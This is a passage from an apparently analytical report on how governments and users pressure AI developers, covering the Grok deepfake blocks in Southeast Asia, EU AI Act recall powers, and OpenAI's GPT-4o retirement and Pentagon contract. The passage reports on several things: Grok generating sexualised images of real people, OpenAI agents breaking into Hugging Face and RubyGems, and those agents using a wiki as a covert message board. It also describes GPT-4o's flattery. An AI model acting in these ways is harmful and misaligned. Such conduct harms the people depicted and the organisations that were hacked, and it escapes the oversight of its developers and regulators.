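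Reports disagree on when Indonesia restored access to Grok. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) said on 26 January that all three countries had already done so. But the Indonesian ministry announced the conditional return only on Saturday 31 January, according to the original wording of its statement in Carmona's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026). ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reports that the ministry had "begun processing" the restoration on Sunday. Polri's *Ministry Normalizes Grok AI Access Following X Corp's Compliance Commitment* (2026), from the Indonesian police news portal, gives the same start date. ContentAsia was therefore about a week early on Indonesia. The exact hour Grok came back is less certain, since providers can take time to remove a block.

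| | Block began | Access returned | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | From 1 February | 22 days |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | 12 days |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | 5 days |

Indonesia kept its block in place longest and got the most detailed terms. X sent Communications Minister Meutya Hafid a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, stricter enforcement of its policies and a procedure for responding to incidents. Sabar said the ministry would keep testing whether these measures worked and would block Grok again if it found violations.

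### Did X and xAI keep their promises?

X had announced its main changes on 14 January, while Indonesia and Malaysia were still blocking Grok. The Express Tribune (2026) and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describe three commitments:

- Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, in any country and even for paying users.
- X would stop Grok's users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where such images are illegal.
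- X would remove posts containing non-consensual nudity or sexual abuse of children.

The first commitment applied worldwide but covered only Grok's public account on X. The second applied to people using the separate app or website only if their country banned such images.

Reuters tested this gap by having nine reporters in the United States and Britain give Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and ask for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. With so few requests, the fall from 82% to 67% could be chance. Three rival chatbots, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, refused the same or nearly the same requests, so effective safeguards were possible. The reporters did find that Grok's public account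 had stopped producing the earlier flood of images. They did not test Grok in Southeast Asia, where X may have applied stricter limits.

Fontana and colleagues measured the public account, where X's promise was strongest. They collected about 50,000 conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model flagged suspicious cases, and a human annotator confirmed that in 1,526 of them, about 3% of all the conversations, Grok had complied with a user's request for sexualised imagery of a real person. The share is slightly lower without the 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person pictured. The true rate may have been somewhat higher, because the researchers could not retrieve images from another 1,436 conversations, and X may have removed some of those for breaking its rules.

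These figures are hard to compare with January's 41% and 65%, which counted sexualised images of any kind, but the fall is so large that the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain all of it. The public account had improved a great deal, but throughout the five weeks of the study it was still doing what X had said it would no longer do. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so X could presumably have prevented many of them by suspending a few accounts.

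Complaints continued through the year. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. On 23 November the American states of Virginia and Oregon sued X, xAI (by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence) and other Musk companies. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), Virginia alleges that X's January statements were misleading because people could still make such images through the app and website. The state also says that the limit to paying users merely made the abuse profitable. No court has ruled on these claims yet. The company says it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and it has sued some of the users itself.

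On the evidence so far, X partly complied, and the harm decreased but did not stop. The three governments had reserved the right to block Grok again, but none seems to have done so. This may be because X behaved better in those countries than elsewhere, or because monitoring a chatbot takes more staff than ordering a block.

Stricter rules for Grok would not necessarily have stopped the abuse either, since people can move to other tools. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that both sharing and requests increased on three forums after the United States criminalised sharing such images and a notorious deepfake website closed. But people who use specialist forums are probably more determined than someone who types a request under a stranger's photograph, so making Grok refuse might still prevent a lot of casual abuse.

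### How much credit do the three governments deserve?

X was under pressure from much larger markets at the same time. India's technology ministry wrote to X on 2 January, gave it 72 hours to respond, and later extended the deadline, according to LexisNexis. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. Three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, and California's attorney general opened an inquiry shortly before X announced its changes. The European Union opened a formal investigation on 26 January.

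xAI limited image generation on X to paying users the day before the first block, so no block caused that change, though Malaysia's two notices may have contributed. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks came a few days before X's announcement of 14 January and could have contributed to it, but the Philippine block came two days after it and could not have. X changed how Grok's public account worked worldwide, and Britain, California and the app stores could all threaten it with much larger losses. It would probably have made that change without those two earlier blocks, perhaps a little later.

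The governments can more plausibly take credit for the concessions that X and xAI made to them directly. X wrote to the Indonesian minister and met Malaysian officials, and xAI approached the Philippine cybercrime agency. This probably would not have happened in January without the blocks. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, observed that the three countries had already taken enforcement measures while the United States and Europe were still deliberating, and called them "emerging early movers" in AI oversight. Their example may have made it more embarrassing for larger governments to do nothing, but this effect was probably modest because India and Britain were already demanding changes before the first block.

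### Small markets and a cheap promise

The bargaining model helps explain why X offered concessions and why they were modest. More than 400 million people live in the three countries, and Indonesia is one of the world's largest social media markets. But advertisers and subscribers there generally pay much less per person than those in the United States, so the three countries' share of X's revenue was probably far smaller than their share of its users. X also stayed open during the blocks and could keep selling advertisements. Its monthly loss was therefore probably small, and judging by that loss alone, it could have waited.

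Complying was even easier for X than waiting. By the time the three governments lifted their blocks, X had already announced its worldwide changes for other reasons. It could satisfy them by repeating those promises in a letter or a meeting and adding a few local measures. Redesigning the app and website to refuse such requests everywhere would have been a bigger concession, because xAI had marketed Grok partly as a chatbot that would answer requests others refused.

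The governments lost little by blocking a chatbot with many competitors, and could have kept the blocks in place for longer. Trade agreements can make keeping a block in place riskier by limiting the digital rules a small state may impose. But these blocks were so easy to bypass that each extra week probably prevented little harm, which gave the governments a reason to accept a promise and lift them.

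The governments could have made a stronger threat, to block X itself. That would have cost X advertising revenue and closed the main way Grok's images reached the public, but it would also have cut millions of people off from a network they used for news, business and politics. The governments could have increased the pressure with less disruption by agreeing on the same tests for Grok before any of them restored access. Instead, each negotiated separately, so X could win them back one at a time.

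### Earlier suspensions in Italy and South Korea

Italy suspended ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. At the end of March, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing the lack of age checks and of a legal basis for training on the data. OpenAI itself blocked users in Italy, so the authority did not need internet providers to do so. Some users still got around the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing censorship rose.

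OpenAI restored access on 28 April after publishing fuller privacy information, letting Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and adding an age confirmation for Italian users. The authority continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, which OpenAI appealed. Italy had more leverage than its market size alone would have given it because it was enforcing European Union privacy law, and other European authorities had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT during the suspension.

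South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, lasted about ten weeks, from 15 February to 28 April 2025. DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean app stores on the advice of the country's privacy regulator. This mainly prevented new downloads, because people who already had the app could keep using it and the website stayed open. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without their consent. DeepSeek stopped those transfers, published a privacy policy in Korean and let users refuse to have their prompts used for training. The app then returned to the stores. The regulator told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already passed on, but it would be very difficult to verify the deletion from Seoul.

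Both regulators asked mostly for things they could check by opening the service, such as a privacy notice, an objection form or an age screen. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines needed Grok to refuse harmful requests that users could phrase in many different ways. A regulator can check that only by testing the chatbot repeatedly, including after each update.

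## The European Union's power to recall a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the European Union's executive, has been able to inspect AI models and ask their developers to take them off the European market. By early December it had not announced restricting, withdrawing or recalling any model. It had requested information from more than 30 developers, questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking by their AI agents, and publicly reminded both companies that it could order a recall.

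The EU is a much richer market than the three countries that blocked Grok in January, and it has a law written to let it recall models. But American companies control most of the leading models, so the Commission still needs the developer to carry out a recall.

### From a request for documents to a recall

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. Bertuzzi (2026) explains in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* that lawmakers first meant the Act to cover only applications of AI, and added the underlying models after ChatGPT launched in 2022. The Act calls these *general-purpose AI models* because they can do many kinds of task and go into many products. Developers must document these models. Developers of the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August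 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

The Commission's AI Office does most of the enforcement. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model, and independent experts can do this on the Commission's behalf. The procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let the Commission ask for source code, weights and as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging so that the company cannot see what the testers try.

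Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a developer to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article doesn't set this condition for a recall, which only has to be necessary and appropriate, like any other measure. A court would probably still want strong evidence before accepting a recall as proportionate.

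Before any of these steps, the AI Office may hold a *structured dialogue*, where the developer can explain its tests and safeguards. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where a company can avoid a formal finding that it broke the rules by promising to change its conduct. Anthropic made similar promises to Washington in June to get its models back, but Washington set no criteria for reimposing its controls. The Commission's rules do list grounds for reopening a case, including broken commitments and misleading information.

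### What happens if a developer refuses

A "request" under Article 93 is close to an order, because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that ignores it. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that withholds information or blocks an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

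These articles do not let the Commission switch a model off or tell internet providers to block it. It is also unclear whether the Commission can keep increasing the penalty until the developer complies. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which usually build up for as long as a company refuses to comply, but only in explaining how to set the amount. The paragraph that grants the power to punish mentions only fines.

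The procedural rules add a faster procedure for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, the Commission can provisionally find that the developer has broken the Act and order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. None of the four articles mentions interim measures, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power the Act does not contain.

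### Withdrawal, recall and what they could reach

Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal as preventing an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall also affects customers who already have the system, by having it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. Both definitions cover AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, and Article 3 does not define either term for models. If the same meanings apply to models, withdrawing a model would stop new sales and sign-ups, and recalling it would also cut off existing customers.

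A developer could carry out either measure on a hosted model within hours by closing European accounts, refusing connections from European IP addresses and telling its cloud partners to do the same. Some people would still reach the model through a VPN, but most businesses that had built products on it would lose those products.

The model would keep running outside Europe, because Article 93 concerns the European market. This is a serious limit in the cases that prompted talk of recalls, where AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. An agent on an American server can attack a European website even if Europeans can't buy access to the model behind it. In those cases, better security at the developer would help more than a recall.

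The Act covers free supply in the course of a commercial activity, so developers of open-weight models are not exempt merely because they charge nothing. A withdrawal could end official downloads in Europe and close the developer's own hosted version, but even a recall could not disable copies on private machines. A company that builds a copy into its own product counts as a separate provider under the Act, so regulators would have to pursue such companies one by one. National authorities would handle many of those cases, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* explains.

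### The first four months

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with the two companies over hacking by their models when its powers took effect. One of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a large site for sharing AI models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received one, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Most of the requests went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, so they were partly a way of finding out who was complying at all. The Commission has not disclosed whether OpenAI or Anthropic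 received one.

More incidents came to light in September. On the 5th, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. It filed an incident report with the Commission, which would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks. On the 11th, researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the attack. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

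Also on 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about OpenAI's agents. Regnier said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Regnier was describing a legal power, and he did not name a model or set a deadline.

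The Commission was investigating both companies by mid-October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and was still questioning them in late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents at all. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If an agent escaped from a test of an unreleased model, the developer could argue that the rules did not yet apply. The Commission could reasonably reply that some duties seem to begin before release, because developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

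### When would a developer rather pay the fine?

Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of €40 billion a year, including €8 billion from the EU. The maximum fine, 3% of worldwide revenue, would be €1.2 billion. That is less than two months of the developer's EU revenue, so leaving the EU to avoid the fine would seem unwise.

A developer's European revenue overstates what it would lose by leaving, because it would also save the cost of serving Europe. If a quarter of that revenue is left after those costs, leaving would cost the developer €2 billion a year. That is still more than the maximum fine, but the loss would take about seven months to exceed the fine.

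The developer's third choice is to stay in the EU market, refuse to comply and pay the fine. Whether this is attractive depends on what the Commission demands. In the table, the cost of new safeguards is also invented, and recalling the newest model costs only €500 million because many customers switch to the developer's older models.

| Commission's demand | Cost of complying for a year | Maximum fine | Cheaper choice |
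|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | €100 million | €1.2 billion | Comply |
| Recall the newest model | €500 million | €1.2 billion | Comply |
| Recall every model | €2 billion | €1.2 billion | Refuse and pay |

The conclusion in the middle row is the least certain. The Commission has to consider proportionality and how serious and how long the infringement was, so it may fine a developer much less than the maximum. A developer that expected a €300 million fine would still add the safeguards, but it would lose less by paying the fine than by recalling its newest model. A second fine for continued refusal could make recall the better option, as could damage to the developer's reputation, since banks and governments may not want to buy from a company that openly defies its regulator.

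By contrast, Google's parent, Alphabet, earns most of its revenue from advertising. Christoph estimates that 3% of its turnover would exceed €9 billion, so its maximum fine could be far larger than what it earns from selling access to models in Europe.

The €15 million figure applies to any developer with turnover below €500 million. A start-up that makes €2 million a year in Europe would need more than seven years to earn that much, and might well leave. It would still be liable for earlier breaches, because the Commission has five years to impose a fine, but the Commission would struggle to collect the money from a company with no European assets.

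### Staff, tariffs and dependence

The Commission would need good evidence to defend a recall in court but has few people to gather it. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission also has to compete with AI companies for specialists. It plans to draw on a panel of scientists and on outside AI safety firms, which should help with individual evaluations. But developers release new models every few months, and an evaluation of one model may be of little use in judging its successor.

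The Commission also reserves its formal powers for cases where technical dialogue with developers is not enough. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes such dialogue as "a first tool of choice". This is sensible when a developer knows much more about its model than the regulator does, but it also gives a developer that wants to delay an easy way to do so.

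American retaliation could cost the EU more than the dispute itself. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that Donald Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might also treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. Tariffs would also affect exporters that have nothing to do with AI, and they would probably complain to their governments.

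This pressure has not stopped the Commission from acting against American companies. On 3 December it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). But a preliminary finding costs Meta nothing yet, while a recall would immediately damage an American company's sales. The US government might be less hostile to a recall if it also thought the model dangerous, as it did with Fable and Mythos in June.

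A recall would also hurt European companies. Cornelißen advises them to list the loss of a model in the EU as a separate project risk, to plan for a second supplier or a model they run themselves, and to write their software so that they can switch models by changing a setting. Companies that take this advice make a recall less disruptive and therefore easier for the Commission to order, but it is hard to tell how many have done so. Companies that have built products around one model would have good reason to lobby against its recall, and their number will grow each year.

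### Grok and the postponed rules

The Commission's handling of Grok suggests that it is willing to open cases but slow to finish them. On 26 January it began a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The main question, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), is whether X properly assessed and reduced these risks before adding Grok's features in the EU. The Commission also warned that it might impose interim measures if X made no meaningful changes, according to the Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*.

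More than ten months later, the investigation had produced no outcome. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) makes a strong case that X neglected its duties. None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it that X should have assessed it. She also warns that if the Commission cannot enforce the law here, where the content is so plainly illegal, it will struggle with more contested harms such as disinformation.

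X had changed how Grok's public account worked before the investigation began, which made the case less urgent. The Commission may also be taking its time to build a case that can win in court. Even so, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had imposed and lifted their blocks within about three weeks. A recall would have to survive the same kind of legal challenge as a decision on Grok, and the technical evidence would probably be harder to gather.

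The EU has also postponed part of the AI Act. Lawmakers moved the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Christoph explains that the original proposal tied the delay to whether technical standards and testing bodies were ready. That is a fair reason, but the delay shows that the EU will move a deadline when companies and regulators are unprepared.

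The same package of amendments did not delay the powers over general-purpose models. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers relaxed the broad rules that affect many European businesses, but kept or tightened those aimed at AI developers and obvious abuse. Vergnolle doubts that another ban will help much unless the Commission vigorously enforces the law it already has.

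### Does the threat work without a recall?

The EU's power to recall a model can change developers' behaviour even when the EU doesn't use it. In June, two months before enforcement began, Anthropic agreed to share Mythos with the EU, which had been asking for months. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. Most leading Western developers, though not Meta, have also signed a voluntary code of practice on complying with the Act. Christoph notes that signatories can expect more trust from the Commission and fewer requests for information.

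The Digital Services Act offers some support too. The Commission fined nobody in the first year of its early cases under it, but Christoph argues that platforms took their duties more seriously once the Commission began asking questions and publishing findings. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that X eventually submitted a plan to correct separate breaches, and that the Commission approved the plan in July.

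None of this required a company to give up a product. Anthropic may have had other reasons to share Mythos, such as wanting good relations with governments that might buy it. OpenAI did not file a formal report on RubyGems, which suggests that the threat has not made developers especially cautious, though OpenAI may have believed the incident fell below the reporting threshold. The evidence so far fits the table above. Developers will probably provide access and add safeguards to avoid a fight with the Commission, but they have much less reason to accept a long recall.

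The Commission's most credible threat is probably to keep a new model out of Europe. No European business depends on a model that is not yet on sale, and the developer would lose only future revenue. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to reach the EU a few weeks late while developers finish their compliance work. If the Commission found a serious problem during those weeks, it could ask for changes before European customers came to depend on the model.

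## Users against OpenAI: GPT-4o and the Pentagon contract

Users of a chatbot can leave, or stay and complain, but they cannot fine its developer, as the European Commission can, or tell internet providers to block it. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving *exit* and complaining *voice* in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which applied the terms to a declining firm's customers and to members of organisations and states.

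Customers who leave a firm (exit) take their money away without explaining what went wrong. Those who complain (voice) do explain it, but the firm can safely ignore them unless it thinks they might leave or turn others against it. Hirschman also noticed that exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave and would have been the most effective complainers. What he called loyalty delays their departure and gives complaints time to work.

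Within seven months, two groups of OpenAI's users tried to make the company reverse a decision it had made without them, and both got part of what they wanted. In August 2025, some users demanded the return of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI had withdrawn, and relied almost entirely on complaints. In February and March 2026, others deleted the app because OpenAI had agreed to supply the American military.

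### OpenAI removes GPT-4o twice

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5, made it the default, and took GPT-4o away from most users at once. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch broadcast. Users began protesting within hours, many on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the model back for paying subscribers.

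Altman then promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, as TechBriefly (2026) reports. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This time it did not reverse the decision.

The users' victory in August therefore lasted about six months, and it was narrower than it first appeared. Free users did not get the model back. By late September, ChatGPT could also switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Those were probably the conversations that mattered most to people who used GPT-4o as a confidant.

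### What the protesters wanted

Two studies examine what people posted on X under the hashtag. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the first protest, using 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and checked it against ten overlapping categories, but more than half fitted none. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or creative projects. One user wrote of a companion that ran on GPT-4o: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

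Lai also tested whether people who felt that OpenAI had taken away their choice protested differently, using a word search to grade how strongly each post described a loss of choice. Of the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of the other posts. They were not similarly more likely to express grief. This result is suggestive at best, because the sample is tiny and complaining of being "forced" is already close to making a claim about rights. Still, it seems plausible that an earlier warning would have caused less anger.

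Wu's study is much larger and covers both removals, with 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu wrote the categories and had an AI model, GPT-4o mini, assign posts to them. About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and some gave two:

- 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship with the model.
- 31% cited its style or the quality of its answers.
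- 29% cited users' rights.
- 28% said that nothing equivalent had replaced it.

Among posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, slightly more than the 42% that asked for continued access. Only 1% asked for compensation or a similar remedy. These percentages are rough because Wu has so far checked only the classification of reasons, not of demands, by comparing it with one human reader's classification of 200 posts. Neither study shows what ordinary ChatGPT users thought, since both cover only people who cared enough to use the hashtag. The average account in Wu's data posted about ten times.

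Both studies found very little discussion of leaving. Wu classified only 2.3% of posts as being about alternatives and how to move to them. According to Lai, many users saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, which they could reach only through OpenAI, so leaving would have meant losing the companion. This attachment made the protesters persistent but less likely to cancel.

### Why the second protest failed

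The second protest did not fail for lack of noise. In Wu's data, posting reached its highest level around the February retirement.

OpenAI's position had changed. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored GPT-4o in August because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It had since given its newer models more personality and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

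The 0.1% figure may understate GPT-4o's popularity. If OpenAI counted all ChatGPT users, most of those counted had free accounts and could not have chosen GPT-4o. If one user in twenty pays, for example, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice.

Even so, the threat of users leaving was small. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* puts ChatGPT's audience in early March at 900 million people a week, and 0.1% of that is 900,000. If each of them paid $20 a month and a tenth cancelled in protest, OpenAI would lose $1.8 million a month, very little for a company of its size. OpenAI could not have made this calculation confidently in August, because it had just removed the model that most people used by default. Putting GPT-4o back in the menu was cheap, and it gave OpenAI six months to see how many people would choose it.

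Another likely reason, which OpenAI's announcement does not mention, is the model's tendency to flatter. The company had withdrawn an update in April 2025 because it made GPT-4o too agreeable. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, OpenAI listed reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the improvements. A model that agrees too readily can encourage a delusion or a dangerous plan, and OpenAI was by then facing lawsuits over the suicides of ChatGPT users. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

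Many users replied that the newer models were colder or less useful, and that critics were wrong to portray users as addicted or deluded. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* reports that some raised concerns about accessibility. These benefits are hard to weigh against the danger. Someone who found comfort in GPT-4o may have been right that it helped them, even if the same behaviour harmed someone else.

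The users could also have pointed out that OpenAI let some customers keep the model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that developers could still use it through the API, which connects OpenAI's models to other companies' software. Business and education customers could keep it inside their custom chatbots until 3 April. If flattery was the main worry, there is a case for treating these customers differently, since people are less likely to confide in a company's invoice tool than in a private chat. But large customers also have contracts and technical staff, which Wu argues protect them from sudden changes in a way that individual users can't match.

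A determined user could have moved to the API, but this was a poor substitute because on 17 February OpenAI removed the version that was updated to match ChatGPT's GPT-4o. A fixed version from November 2024 remained. Users also could not run GPT-4o on their own machines, because OpenAI had never published its weights.

Users got more warning of later retirements. In May 2026, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days before retiring o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The protests may have contributed to the longer notice, but that would be difficult to prove.

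### The QuitGPT boycott

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its rival Anthropic had just refused the Pentagon's terms because it wanted firmer limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT and switch to other chatbots.

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. One-star reviews rose 775%, and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, reached first place in Apple's US App Store.

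The effect on ChatGPT's audience was smaller than these percentages suggest. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of deletions, and the app's American daily users fell only 2% from the previous week. Visits to the website fell 17%, but that figure compares just two days. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, so some people who deleted it may have kept paying.

The organisers' figures are no easier to interpret. QuitGPT claimed in early March that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, and a figure of 2.5 million also circulated. Farrant explains in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that the 1.5 million included people who had shared a message or signed up on the campaign's website, as well as those who had cancelled. Even if all 1.5 million had left, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.2% of its weekly users.

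A boycott by a small share of users can cost a company more than a contract brings in. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) values OpenAI's Pentagon contract at $200 million. OpenAI would lose that much revenue in a year if about 830,000 subscribers stopped paying $20 a month. Nobody outside the company knows how many cancelled, but the number was probably well below 830,000, since many boycotters had free accounts or only shared a post. The contract may also have been worth more to OpenAI than its price, because it improved relations with a government that had just turned against Anthropic.

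### What OpenAI changed in the contract

OpenAI amended the terms on 2 March, three days after making the deal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains both the original extracts and the additions.

| | Original terms | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance, tracking or monitoring |
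| Personal data bought from companies | No specific rule | The surveillance ban covers it |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | No specific rule | They need a new agreement |
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Autonomous weapons | AI may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | No change |

The rule on bought data closes a gap, because American agencies can buy phone location records and similar data from companies, and the law on this is unclear. Anthropic had reportedly sought similar protection in its own talks (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the new surveillance terms a significant improvement but noted that they did not address autonomous weapons.

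The surveillance terms have weaknesses too. They forbid only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so a court might accept that an agency had gathered information on Americans by accident while looking for something else. The two clauses OpenAI published do not mention the NSA, though OpenAI says separately that the department "affirmed" the agency's exclusion. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's "muddled messaging" that week raised more doubts about how far it would go to please the government. Some OpenAI employees and outside analysts wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract, which would have settled at least some of these questions.

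To limit the use of its models in weapons, OpenAI relied mainly on running them only in the cloud. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is a sensible safeguard for a drone that loses its connection, but it is less reassuring when a model on a server helps choose targets for people to approve.

Users can't take all the credit for the amendment, which The Decoder links to criticism from OpenAI's own employees as well as to cancellations. Many employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and one research scientist wrote publicly that he did not think the deal was worth it. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered", particularly about new ways AI might enable legal surveillance (quoted in TechRadar). The amendment answered some of those questions, but QuitGPT's objections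 were broader and included the use of AI in weapons.

The employees and lawyers probably had more influence on the wording, while the cancellations and bad publicity made OpenAI hurry. In a memo to staff, Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", which suggests he was worried about the company's reputation. Agreeing also required little of the Pentagon, which, according to OpenAI, already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. As with X's promises to Indonesia, the stronger side gave way where it had little to lose and kept what it most wanted.

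### Did the users come back?

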